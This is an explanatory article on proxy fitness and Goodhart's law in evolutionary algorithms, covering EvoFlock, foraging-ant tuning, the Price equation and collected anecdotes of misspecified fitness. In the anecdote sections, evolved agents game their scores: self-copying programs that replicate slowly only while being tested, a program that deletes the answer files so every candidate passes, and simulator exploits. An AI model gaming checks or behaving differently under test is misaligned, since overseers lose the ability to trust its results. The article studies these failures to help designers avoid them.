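# Proxy fitness in evolutionary algorithms that tune agent behaviour, and what happens when fitness counts interactions

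## How does an evolutionary algorithm tune an agent's behaviour?

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search method loosely modelled on natural selection. It keeps a collection of possible solutions to a problem, scores them, discards poor ones and makes new ones by mixing and randomly altering the rest. Engineers have used such methods since the 1960s, for problems as different as shaping fan blades and scheduling factory work. They also use them to tune agents, including simulated birds, robots, the drivers in a traffic model and, more recently, programs built on language models. An agent's behaviour depends on its settings, and the settings interact. If a simulated bird is set to steer a little harder away from its neighbours, the whole flock may scatter, and another setting then needs changing too.

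Evolutionary algorithms are metaheuristics, methods that improve a solution by trying candidates and scoring them, without using the problem's equations. This suits agents because nobody has a formula that predicts how a flock will look from its steering parameters, so someone has to run the simulation. The search ranks its trials by a number that usually stands in for something the designer cannot measure directly. When the designer wants a good social outcome, a common stand-in is an interaction count, which adds up contacts, messages, clicks or similar events. Whether a stand-in still reflects the designer's goal after thousands of rounds of selection depends on the search as much as on the number chosen.

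### One cycle of a genetic algorithm

The best-known evolutionary algorithm is the genetic algorithm, which John Holland set out in 1975. It works on a population of candidates, each a complete setting of whatever the designer is tuning, such as a list of numbers, the weights of a neural network, a prompt or a program. The first population is usually random, and most of its candidates tend to perform very badly.

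First, an evaluator tests each candidate, and a rule called the fitness function turns the result into a score. The evaluator may be a simulator, a test suite, another model or a group of people. For an agent, testing a candidate means running the agent with those settings for a while and measuring what happens.

Selection then decides which candidates become parents. Some algorithms take a fixed share from the top of the ranking. Others hold tournaments, drawing a few candidates at random and picking the best of those. Either way, high scorers leave more offspring, and how strongly the algorithm favours them is called selection pressure. Breeding from the top five of a hundred applies far more pressure than breeding from the top fifty. Heavy pressure brings quick gains, but the population soon fills with near-copies of one candidate, and combining them produces little that is new.

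Crossover combines the settings of two parents. In a simple version, the child takes each number from one parent or the other at random, so parents with the settings (0.8, 12, 40) and (0.3, 20, 35) might produce (0.8, 20, 35). Mutation changes some of the child's numbers by a small random amount, such as from 20 to 20.7, which lets the population reach values that neither parent had. In the last step, replacement, the child takes the place of an existing candidate. A generational algorithm replaces much or all of the population at once, while a steady-state algorithm replaces one candidate at a time. Then scoring starts again, and the loop repeats until the computing budget runs out or the scores stop rising. The best-scoring candidate at the end is called the champion, and it is normally the one the designer keeps.

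Other metaheuristics search differently. Evolution strategies work mostly by mutating lists of real numbers, and adapt the size of the mutations during the run. Particle swarm optimisation moves its candidates through the space of settings without breeding them, and each is drawn towards the best point it has visited and the best that the others have found. Simulated annealing repeatedly changes a single candidate at random. It keeps every improvement and sometimes keeps a change for the worse, with a probability that shrinks over time.

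### Goal, proxy and Goodhart's law

All of these procedures select by comparing fitness values, and nothing in them refers to what the designer wants. If a graceful flock and a heap of birds in a corner have the same fitness, the algorithm treats them the same. If the heap's fitness is slightly higher, the algorithm selects the heap to produce offspring.

The goal is the outcome the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it, and the proxy is the measurable quantity used in its place as the fitness score. Flocking, for example, is easy to recognise but hard to measure. *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* calls coordinated motion a "prototypical case" of a behaviour that people understand well but for which they have no ready fitness function. In 1996 Zaera, Cliff and Bruten tried to evolve schooling in simulated fish and got only clumping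 and scattering. *Evolving flocking in embodied agents* (Ramos, Oliveira and colleagues, 2019) reports that the three blamed the difficulty of writing a simple function that measures schooling, but never specified which functions they had tried.

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", a wording that comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in 1975, about monetary policy. He said that statistical regularities tend to collapse when a government relies on them for control. In his setting, people could change their behaviour in response to the policy. In a genetic algorithm, a measure can fail in the same way without anyone responding to it, because the algorithm produces many candidates and keeps those that score well, for whatever reason.

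*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes Goodhart's law as an effect that amplifies misspecification. The target a designer picks normally correlates with what the designer wants, sometimes very closely, but optimisation amplifies the remaining gap. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy and finds that pushing the proxy ever higher can either maximise or minimise the goal, depending on the statistics of the goal and the discrepancy. Goodhart's law is therefore a tendency, and its strength in a given case takes some work to determine.

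### An early case: foraging ants

Calvez and Hutzler made an early case for tuning simulated agents this way in *Automatic Tuning of Agent-Based Models Using Genetic Algorithms* (2005). An agent-based model reproduces a complex system by simulating its members individually. Such models have many parameters, a small change in one can transform the behaviour of the whole system, and some collective effects appear only in a narrow range of settings. Trying values by hand is slow, and trying every combination is impossible once there are more than a few parameters. They proposed treating tuning as an optimisation problem, where a modeller who wants realism searches for the parameter values that bring the simulation closest to field data, and an engineer who wants a working system searches for the values that make it do its task best.

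One difficulty they reported is how long a run takes. The total is the number of candidates times the number of generations times the time per evaluation, so 20 candidates, 100 generations and a ten-minute simulation take nearly two weeks. They tried to save time by training a neural network to predict the scores, but gave that up, at least for the time being, after disappointing results.

Choosing what to measure, and when, is harder. Their example was a standard model of ants that search for food and, on the way home, lay a chemical trail that other ants follow. Lines of ants form between nest and food and later dissolve, so a score taken at the wrong moment can miss them. Some collective effects also depend mainly on an observer's interpretation, and the observer may struggle to express them as a number.

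Fitness scores are also noisy, because the simulation involves chance and two runs with identical parameters give different results. Calvez and Hutzler measured how far the score from a few runs strayed from the average of a hundred. When the score was the amount of food brought home in a fixed period, a single run was off by about 35 per cent. Ten runs cut the error to about 10 per cent and twenty to about 7. The time needed to collect all the food was a steadier measure, with an error of about 11 per cent from one run.

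Their own demonstration is a small example of a proxy. The stated goal was to optimise foraging, and the fitness was the amount of food that ten ants brought home between time steps 100 and 200. The algorithm could adjust two parameters, how fast the chemical spreads and how fast it evaporates. After 100 generations, the best candidates had the ants working all three food sources at once, as one would hope. These candidates also had a low evaporation rate, about 8 per cent, so when a source ran out, its trail remained and the ants were slow to move to another. A persistent trail raises fitness within the scoring window but hinders a colony that has to keep eating after step 200, which the fitness function did not take into account.

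Calvez and Hutzler concluded that, in general, the search fits a model tightly to one fitness function, and the model may do poorly by another. They suggested scoring each candidate under several starting conditions, with the food in different places, but noted that this would make the runs even longer.

### EvoFlock

Twenty-one years later, the procedure is much the same, though computers are faster. Craig Reynolds devised boids, the 1987 computer model in which simulated birds flock by reacting to their neighbours. He tried to evolve flocking in 1993, but later judged the attempt not very successful. In *EvoFlock*, Reynolds (2026) returns to the problem with a genetic algorithm that tunes a flocking model he wrote by hand.

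The model has 15 adjustable parameters, which start at random values. They include the weights a boid gives to keeping its distance from its neighbours, lining up with them and staying close to them, and the distances and angles within which each of these applies. Others set the largest force a boid can exert and how long before a predicted collision it should start to turn. Each boid reacts to its seven nearest neighbours. To score a candidate, the program simulates 200 boids for 500 time steps, about 17 seconds of flight, in a closed space full of obstacles. This gives 100,000 "boid-steps" to measure.

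The program divides a population of 300 candidates into semi-isolated groups, with occasional migration between them. At each update it picks a group and draws three candidates from it at random. It deletes the worst of the three, crosses the other two and puts their child in the empty place. This selection is gentle because a mediocre candidate survives unless it is the worst of the three drawn, so the population keeps its variety for longer. A run has 30,000 updates, equivalent to 100 generations, and takes about two hours on a laptop.

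Three objectives make up the fitness, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Spacing.** A boid gets full marks at any step when its nearest neighbour is between two and four body diameters away, with the mark falling to zero on either side. The score is the average over all boid-steps.
- **Speed.** Full marks go to speeds between 19 and 21 metres per second, again averaged over all boid-steps.
- **Obstacle avoidance.** The program takes the fraction of boid-steps without a collision and raises it to the 500th power.

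That exponent makes the score fall sharply as collisions increase. Ten collisions in 100,000 boid-steps give a score of 0.95, a hundred give 0.61, and a thousand give less than 0.01, even though 99 per cent of boid-steps are still collision-free. With an ordinary average, a flock that flies through walls one per cent of the time would get a nearly perfect score.

The program then multiplies the three scores, so good scores on two objectives can't make up for a very bad score on the third. For example, a flock with perfect spacing and speed but an obstacle score of 0.1 gets a product of 0.1, whereas the average would be 0.7. A score of zero would make the product zero regardless of the other two scores, so Reynolds first rescales each score to run from 0.01 to 1. Multiplying works here because the objectives are mostly compatible. When objectives conflict, as strength and low cost do in a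 bridge, a person may have to choose among the compromises.

EvoFlock runs four simulations of each candidate, each with a different start, and uses the lowest score in tournaments so that a poor candidate is less likely to survive by luck. In a population of hundreds, over thousands of updates, some poor candidates will do well in a single simulation. EvoFlock also stores each candidate's score and reuses it in later tournaments, so a lucky score would keep helping that candidate survive. If a poor parameter set has a one-in-ten chance of scoring well in one simulation, it has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of scoring well in all four. The four simulations run on separate processor cores, so they add little waiting time.

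Reynolds now wonders whether this precaution is wasted effort, and cites a theoretical result from Antipov and Doerr (2024), *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*. The paper analyses a simple algorithm with one parent and one mutated child, on a standard problem in which fitness is the number of consecutive ones at the start of a string of bits. If the algorithm rescores the parent at every comparison, it tolerates only very rare noise, and the tolerable rate falls roughly as the inverse square of the string's length. If it keeps the parent's first score, it tolerates noise in a constant fraction of evaluations and still finishes in time proportional to the square of the length, as it would without noise. Intuitively, a lucky score does limited harm because mutation soon produces a candidate that deserves it. The proof is sound, but it compares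 rescoring with not rescoring, and EvoFlock already does not rescore. It does not address how many simulations should go into the first score, and the ants' 35 per cent error is a reason to want more than one.

A typical run ends with a best fitness of about 0.83, though some of 38 otherwise identical runs finished as low as 0.76. Doubling the number of updates raised the best fitness to about 0.88. These figures measure only the quantity being selected for, so judging the quality of the flocks requires looking at how they fly.

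### What the score got right

Birds in a flock fly on nearly parallel paths, which is probably the first thing people notice about them. EvoFlock has no objective for this alignment, so it was a pleasant surprise that the evolved flocks align anyway. Reynolds attributes this to the spacing objective and thinks it plausible in hindsight, because fast animals that must stay close together without touching, while avoiding obstacles, have little choice but to travel in parallel.

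The hand-written model already contains an alignment rule, whose weight, distance and angle are among the 15 parameters. Evolution found good settings for a flock that aligns, even though the fitness function did not reward alignment, but it did not invent the alignment rule.

Other experiments support the finding, with the same reservation. Ramos and colleagues evolved neural networks to steer small simulated wheeled robots that could sense their neighbours' headings. On a scale where 1 means that every robot faces the same way, the best network evolved with a reward for alignment reached 0.97, and the best evolved without one reached 0.96. *Learning to flock in open space by avoiding collisions and staying together* (Brambati, Celani and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning rather than evolution. In this related method, an agent adjusts its behaviour from rewards and penalties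 as it goes. The agents chose at each step how far to line up with their neighbours and how far to head towards them. The penalty depended only on distance, and the agents learned to fly in close formation, with alignment of about 0.95.

As a control, Brambati and colleagues also changed the penalty so that agents were penalised for straying but not for crowding. The group stayed together, but its members headed for one another and milled about in no common direction. So alignment depends on the half of the spacing rule that keeps agents apart. A designer who thought of flocking as "staying together" and scored only that would have given this unaligned swarm a good score.

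### What the score got wrong

Early versions of EvoFlock capped the boids' speed but set no target for it. Reynolds reports an "annoyingly large" basin of attraction around not moving, meaning a wide region of settings from which small improvements in fitness lead towards a stationary flock. A boid that stays still at a suitable distance from its neighbour has perfect spacing and never hits anything, so it is close to ideal on the two original objectives. Later versions fix this with a speed objective and a new force that pushes each boid towards the target speed, and EvoFlock now multiplies a motionless flock's whole score by 0.01.

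Ramos and colleagues had a milder form of the same problem. Their first fitness function rewarded cohesion, alignment and avoiding collisions, but not travel, and it produced flocks that stayed around their starting point. The researchers then added a term for distance travelled.

Smoothness is a less obvious case. The three objectives together tend to straighten flight paths. Average curvature ranged up to about 1 at the start of a run and had fallen below about 0.04 by the end. Reynolds suggests that this motion might be too smooth for some purposes, and that someone might want something more playful. He added a fourth objective that cuts a flock's score by up to 20 per cent for flying too straight, which took about an hour of programming and a few two-hour runs to adjust. The original score had worked as designed, and Reynolds added to it after seeing the result and learning more about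 what he might want.

EvoFlock's remaining failure is in open space. It tunes its boids among walls and obstacles, and without the walls, the same parameters produce behaviour that Reynolds calls disappointing. Small subflocks head off in different directions and never meet again. This happens somewhat less in the curvature version.

The environment is part of the explanation. In a closed space, separated groups eventually meet again, so the search never had to solve the problem of staying together. The spacing objective is probably another cause. It measures only a boid's spacing from its nearest neighbour, so a group of five that has permanently left the flock can still get a full score. Ramos and colleagues found that this kind of scoring can produce split swarms even when evolution takes place in an open space. They rewarded robots for cohesion and alignment with neighbours inside a 25-centimetre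 sensor range. The champion scored 2.70 out of 3, but its swarm split in two in almost half of the trials. When they instead scored the number of separate groups and the alignment of the whole swarm, the average number of groups at the end fell from 1.42 to 1.19.

A flock can stay together even when its agents are scored locally. The agents of Brambati and colleagues did so in unbounded space, with a penalty that used only each agent's distance to its neighbours. But they trained in that space, and each agent's neighbours were the agents next to it on every side, however far away. An agent at the edge of a departing group would still have neighbours across the gap, and the gap would increase its penalty. In EvoFlock, once a subflock has left, its score no longer depends on the rest of the flock.

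## How have evolved agents scored well and missed the goal?

In EvoFlock, five boids that leave the flock permanently can keep a full spacing score. This is a mild case of misspecified fitness, where a fitness function gives high scores to some candidates the designer would reject. Many people who work with evolutionary algorithms have a similar story, and for decades they told it mainly to colleagues or as comic relief in conference talks. Lehman, Clune and colleagues published 32 of these anecdotes in 2020 in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They chose this "greatest hits" collection, as they call it, from 90 submissions to a call on the field's mailing lists, and included the people behind each story as co-authors.

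About half of the 32 accounts describe solutions that were better than anyone expected or that resemble something in biology. In the failures, the flaw lay in the measure, the simulator, an accidental pattern in the task, or a test that the experimenter had added as a safeguard.

### Flaws in the measure

*Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) showed animated creatures made of jointed blocks that swim, walk and jump. The algorithm evolved their bodies and the networks that drive their joints, using populations of several hundred. Sims hoped the land creatures would evolve limbs or a snake-like wriggle, and he scored each one on its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, the first runs produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, turning their potential energy into speed. Some also somersaulted, which kept them moving for longer. A body that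 topples is much easier to evolve than legs that work together.

Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature fall before scoring began. The simulator ran the body without friction or muscle forces until its centre of mass stopped sinking, then started to measure speed. After that he got creatures that shuffle, hobble, hop and crawl like inchworms. Falling was also a problem in a companion experiment, where two creatures competed to get closest to a cube and a tall one could drop on to it. Sims again let the bodies settle first, and also made taller creatures start further back. Even so, some creatures reached the cube by falling forward with an arm out.

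Peter Krcah later used a different simulator to breed creatures that jump as high as possible. At first, he scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres. Occasionally it produced a tower that never moved but whose centre of gravity was high from the start.

Krcah then scored the greatest height reached by the block that had been lowest at the start, since a motionless tower can't raise its own base. Some creatures now scored almost ten times better, and were also extremely tall. Each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, and the foot swung up into the air as the head came down. The foot was the block being scored, so a longer pole scored higher. Lehman and colleagues report no third version of the fitness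 function.

The second score failed because it followed one particular block. Sims had scored his jumpers on the height of the creature's lowest part. If the program checks at each moment which part is lowest, a toppling pole scores almost nothing, because its head is falling. The two rules sound nearly the same, and a careful person could easily write the wrong one.

Sometimes a fitness measure leaves out a requirement that seemed too obvious to write down. An evolutionary search for lens designs produced one that beat two earlier solutions by a factor of two and met every formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. A geophysics project evolved guesses at the layers of rock underground and scored them with a standard criterion in the field. The winning layouts scored very highly, but an expert found that they showed chaotic heaps of rock that nobody with experience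 of seismic data would accept.

### Flaws in the simulator

Sims's swimmers exploited errors in the physics simulation, although the fitness measure was reasonable. He wanted creatures that swim, so he scored how fast they travelled through simulated water. His first simulator used Euler's method, which moves each body part in a straight line at its current velocity for a short time step, then recalculates. The errors are small when parts move slowly, but with faster motion they add up and can give a body energy that has no physical source. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the errors pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. The collision code had a similar fault, which sent jumpers shooting into the air when they knocked two of their own corners together in a certain way.

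Sims patched both faults. The published version uses a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adapts the time step. The repair seems to have worked, since its swimmers paddle, wag their tails or wind through the water like snakes. The evidence for this case also includes more than recollections, because Sims's 1994 video has a set of "bloopers" showing some of the unexpected methods of cheating.

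Nick Cheney and colleagues ran into a related problem in 2013 with soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, so body size, which was under selection, also determined how accurately each robot was evaluated. The evolved robots shrank to a handful of cells. The time steps then became so long that a robot's bottom cells could sink into the ground before the program registered a collision. The physics engine pushed the cells back up, they sank again, and the robot vibrated its way across the floor. The team raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the program calculated the time step.

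In another case, from 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to it. Candidates scored well if they stopped the aircraft with little stress on the machinery and the pilot. Feldt expected a long run but got nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers, so he looked for a bug. He found none in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. Some candidates produced a force so large that the computer could not store the number, which rolled over to zero. The evaluator then recorded a landing with no stress, although the real forces would have been enormous.

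An evaluator can still have such flaws after years of use. A team at the University of Freiburg used an evolution strategy to play the Atari game Q\*bert, with the game's score as fitness. Their agent completed the first level in an unusual sequence, after which the platforms blinked, the next level never started and the score kept rising. This raised the record from about 24,000 to nearly a million. People had played the game for decades, and even its original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug.

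Fixing one flaw in a fitness function doesn't mean that the next run will be sound. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and used their well-vetted model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The search found an arrangement with an excellent score that put every atom at the same point in space. After the physicists patched the model to rule that out, the search found another arrangement with very low energy that broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

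Evolving on real hardware removes the simulator, but the result can still depend on the conditions of the trial. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations, the circuit did this perfectly, but it relied on manufacturing quirks of that one chip and worked only at the temperature of the lab. Lehman and colleagues list it among the cases that exceeded expectations. The experiment was useful for learning what evolution could do with a chip, but it didn't produce a circuit suitable for manufacture.

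Simulator flaws are still a concern. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) evolved controllers for pairs of small wheeled robots, after first checking the simulated robot's motion. The collision software added a margin of about a millimetre to the wheels, which made the robot 5 per cent too fast. After a correction, it drove at 0.1255 metres per second against an expected 0.1256. It still turned about 4 per cent too slowly, which Montes-Gonzalez attributes to slipping wheels. Such checks are useful, but they cover only the motions someone thought to test, and Sims's first simulator also worked well for ordinary movement.

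### An accidental pattern in the task

In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) studied catastrophic forgetting, a neural network's tendency to lose an old skill while learning a new one. They evolved networks that had to learn, within a simulated lifetime, which foods were nutritious and which were poisonous. A network scored by eating the nutritious foods and leaving the rest. The researchers randomly reassigned which foods were nutritious in each generation, so that evolution could not build the answers into the network.

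In an early version of the experiment, according to Lehman and colleagues, some of the high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. They seemed to identify poison without being able to see it. The researchers traced this to their own procedure, which always alternated food and poison. A network could make the right choices by eating every other item, using only its most recent reward to decide whether to eat the next one.

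The fitness function was sound here, since the researchers did want networks that eat food and avoid poison. But the order of the trials let a network score just as well by keeping time as by learning. Keeping time is far simpler, and simple behaviours tend to turn up first in a search that works by small random changes.

Putting the items in random order solved the problem. In the published experiment, a network meets four foods a day in random order, two nutritious and two poisonous. After five days the season changes and brings four different foods, and then the first set returns to test whether the network remembers it. Each network's score is an average over four lifetimes with different random assignments, and Ellefsen and colleagues tested the final networks on 80 lifetimes. Once the task required learning, the sparse networks, which evolved with a penalty for each connection, learned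 faster and forgot less than networks evolved without one.

Researchers sometimes welcome a solution that exploits a regularity. Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients, with a penalty for stepping off it. The organisms could sense when to turn but not where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best of them to take one step too many. One organism got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping at the right number. Lehman and colleagues present this as an unexpectedly elegant solution. It would presumably fail on a trail of a different length, much as the alternating networks fail when the food arrives in random order. Counting is still treated as a success because it was an interesting thing for an organism to evolve, while alternation is treated as a failure because it made it impossible to study learning.

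### Flaws in the test

Some experiments have no written fitness function. Instead, small programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for limited resources, and the fastest copiers tend to take over. Charles Ofria used such programs to study how organisms cope with high mutation rates. According to Caltech's account of this research, a slow replicator that tolerates mutations can beat a faster one that doesn't.

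Ofria wanted to study that tolerance separately, so he had to stop the organisms from replicating faster, which they could do by performing certain computational tasks. He set the system to pause at every mutation, run the mutant alone in a test environment and measure how fast it replicated. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

Replication rates held steady at first, as Ofria expected, but later began to rise. He eventually realised that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. If a mutation made an organism stop replicating when it received those inputs, the organism passed the test, however fast it replicated elsewhere. Because the test removed other fast mutants, it selected for organisms that stopped replicating during the test. Lehman and colleagues compare this to "playing dead" in front of a predator, though the organisms needed no awareness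 of being tested, only a mutation that tied replication to the inputs.

His first repair removed the difference between the test and the normal environment by drawing the inputs for both from the same random distribution. That helped, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms now used randomness to perform the useful tasks only some of the time, which a single test couldn't reliably catch. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of looking slow during its test, and if it passed, it could replicate faster afterwards.

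The lasting fix was to track replication rates along each line of descent and remove, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. Ofria had noticed the problem because he also recorded replication in the main population, which he did not use to decide which mutants survived.

A candidate can also score well by breaking the test. In 1997, students in an artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament played on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved network, won many games by immediately choosing a square extremely far away. The opposing programs expanded their representation of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. In a program-repair experiment, one evolved program deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which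 every candidate received full marks.

### How often does this happen?

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these stories. The organisers chose 32 from 90, partly for their scientific interest and surely also because they are entertaining. The 90 were not a random sample either, since runs that went as planned produced no anecdote. Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select. This is an opinion, though an informed one, since dozens of experienced people contributed to the paper. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey to measure how often researchers meet such surprises, but point out that it would also depend on self-reports. The sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), adds 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, which were also chosen rather than randomly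 sampled.

Ordinary research papers, by contrast, probably under-report these failures. By convention, they describe only the final, successful experiment, and reviewers often penalise authors who do otherwise. Readers therefore see the repaired fitness function but not the failed versions before it. For that reason, Lehman and colleagues advise practitioners to be more sceptical of their own fitness functions and careful when applying a published method in a new domain.

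Both kinds of record also leave out the failures that nobody noticed. The known failures stood out because Krcah's jumpers improved almost tenfold, the food-and-poison networks were nearly empty, and Feldt's controllers were ready too soon. A champion that exploited a flaw but looked normal and scored moderately well could have been published as a success. We can't tell from the anecdotes how many were.

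The stories can disprove a general claim. One tower that never leaves the ground is enough to show that a sensible-looking measure of jumping can reward something else, however rare such towers are. The range of cases is also useful because each needed a different repair. Changing the swimming score would not have corrected Euler's method, and a perfect simulator would not have changed the order of the food.

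Experiments that report every run give a little more evidence of how often agents score well but miss the goal. Montes-Gonzalez gave pairs of robots a one-bit signal and scored only the time they spent on a patch of food, with no bonus for signalling or for approaching each other. In a small arena without a compass, three independent runs reached similar scores in three different ways. One pair evolved a signal tied to the food, one signalled all the time, and one did not use the signal. When Montes-Gonzalez enlarged the arena, the strategy with the food signal held up best, a difference that the original scores had not shown. Three runs are still very few for judging frequency.

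## Why does selection pull a proxy away from the goal?

It helps a designer to know how selection on a score affects traits that the score leaves out, because anecdotes alone aren't enough to predict when the next failure will occur. Biologists have had an exact formula for this since the early 1970s, when George Price showed how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next.

### The Price equation

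Suppose that each candidate has some value z of a trait and leaves w offspring, and that its offspring differ from it in that trait by δ on average. A bar marks an average over the population. Then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wδ) / w̄

The left side is the change in the population's average trait value. The first term on the right is the effect of selection. Cov(w, z) is the covariance between the trait and the number of offspring, which is positive if candidates with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring and negative if they tend to leave fewer. Dividing by w̄, the average number of offspring, keeps growth of the whole population from counting as a change in the trait. The second term is the effect of transmission, which in a genetic algorithm means whatever crossover and mutation do to the trait. E is an average over all the parents, so E(wδ) / w̄ is the average difference in the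 trait between offspring and parent, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring.

The equation is a mathematical identity, so it holds for any population, and z can be any quantity, even one that nobody has measured. We can therefore let z be how well an agent meets the designer's goal, while the proxy determines reproductive success, w. If we ignore the transmission term, average z rises when its covariance with w is positive and falls when the covariance is negative. Selection can therefore serve a goal that is not in the fitness function, provided that agents with high proxy scores tend to meet that goal better than average.

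For example, suppose that the goal and the proxy both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm keeps the top 10 per cent of candidates on the proxy and gives each of them ten offspring. The selected group then averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy and 0.8 times as much, or 1.40, on the goal. The 1.40 is also the first term of the Price equation, since w is 10 for the selected tenth, 0 for the rest and 1 on average. If the algorithm keeps only the top 1 per cent, the averages are 2.67 on the proxy and 2.13 on the goal. Stronger selection gives a better result on the goal here, although the proxy scores overstate that result by more.

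However, the correlation of 0.8 holds for one population, and selection changes the population. Peter Krcah's jumping creatures, which he first scored on the height of their centre of gravity, can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose four creatures jump 5, 6, 8 and 9 centimetres, and better jumpers score higher. Keeping the top two raises the average jump, which is the goal, from 7 centimetres to 8.5. Now suppose a mutation turns the weakest jumper into a tower, which cannot jump but has the highest centre of gravity. Under the same fitness function, selection now lowers the average jump from 5.75 centimetres to 4.5, because the top two scorers are the tower and the best jumper.

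Inheritance can then reduce or reverse the gain from selection. Most random changes to a good candidate make it worse, so the second term is often negative. If crossover and mutation lower the offspring's goal value by 0.4 standard deviations on average, the goal in the worked example rises by 1.00 instead of 1.40. If they lower it by more than 1.40, the goal falls even though selection favoured it.

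The other effect is that selection accumulates inherited traits that raise the score without serving the goal, just as it accumulates real improvements. If a parent scored well because of a long body, its offspring have long bodies too, and selection can lengthen them further in every generation. Luck in a parent's evaluation does not accumulate, because the offspring do not inherit it and their scores drop back.

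### Four mechanisms

The Price equation does not explain why a covariance weakens or changes sign. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms that can cause this. Their examples involve things like school tests and wind speeds, but each mechanism also occurs in evolved agents.

*Regressional* effects arise because a score is partly error, so choosing the highest scores also means choosing large errors. Examples are the gap between 1.76 and 1.40 and the advantage of an ant colony that wins on a single lucky simulation. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also fairly harmless when the errors are normally distributed, because the top scorer is worse than its score but still good.

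A designer who knows how the errors are distributed can correct for them. With normal scores, the correction shrinks every score towards the average, which gives a better forecast but leaves the ranking, and therefore the selection, unchanged. *Embedded Agency* gives an example where the correction helps more. If the true values have a variance of 1 and every score is exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal odds, then a score of 11 almost certainly means a true value of 1 and a score of −8 a true value of 2, so the correction reverses their order. In practice, the calculation is often infeasible, and it depends on correct assumptions about the errors.

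*Extremal* effects arise when selection moves the population into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Sometimes the proxy was always an approximation, and its errors grow in extreme cases. Karl Sims's first physics simulator, for example, was accurate enough for slow movements but not for very fast twitching. In other cases the relationship changes at a boundary, as it did for Robert Feldt's aircraft brakes when the recorded force rolled over to zero. A designer who has only tried weak selection may not notice either problem.

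*Causal* effects occur when someone notices that two things go together and changes one in the hope of changing the other, like carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term only for interventions. They classify a mistake about causes as a regressional or extremal effect if the designer only selects among existing cases. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which covers language models rather than evolution, uses a broader definition that includes selection. For example, if informative answers tend to be long, a model trained to score answers may learn to reward length, and selecting high-scoring answers then produces longer answers that are no better.

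Krcah's towers fit the looser definition well. Jumping raises a creature's centre of gravity, but so does a longer body, which doesn't help it jump. The towers may even fit the stricter definition, because mutation changes candidates as well as supplying more of them to select from.

*Adversarial* effects involve an agent whose goals conflict with the designer's. Few candidates in a genetic algorithm have goals of their own, but Charles Ofria's self-copying programs come close. His test removed fast replicators while competition in the main population favoured them, so the most successful programs replicated slowly in the test and quickly outside it. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) includes a similar conflict in the selection of embryos in primates and horses. The parent's body assesses an embryo's quality through a chemical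 signal that the embryo produces, so a gene that boosts the signal could spread even if it does nothing for the embryo's health.

According to *Embedded Agency*, the four effects tend to appear in roughly this order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. Evolutionary search fits this order only loosely. Sims got falling creatures in his first runs, probably because a body that topples is easy to find. How early a failure appears seems to depend at least as much on how simple it is.

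### Trade-offs with whatever the score omits

A proxy can also fail because resources are limited. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed in 2020. The goal depends on several features, the proxy counts only some of them, and every feature uses resources. Maximising the proxy then drives every uncounted feature down to its lowest possible value. If one of them were any higher, the optimiser could lower it and use the freed resources to raise a feature the proxy counts. This could produce a lens 20 metres thick if nothing in the specification rewards a compact design.

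In Neth's example, the goal is happiness plus beauty, x + y, and the budget limits 2ˣ + 2ʸ to at most 20. The best outcome within that budget has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If we start with 3 of each and maximise happiness alone, we end with 4.25 happiness and no beauty, so the total falls from 6 to 4.25. But if we start with 2 of each, the same procedure raises the total from 4 to 4.25.

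Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition under which optimising the proxy eventually does harm. Neth objects that the condition guarantees harm only if the neglected features can fall far enough, and in the example they can't fall below zero. Neth also objects that it excludes any goal with a limit on how bad things can get, though proxies can plainly fail for goals like that too. Neth prefers to ask whether the best outcomes possible with the available resources include some of what the proxy omits. If they do, maximising the proxy won't reach those outcomes.

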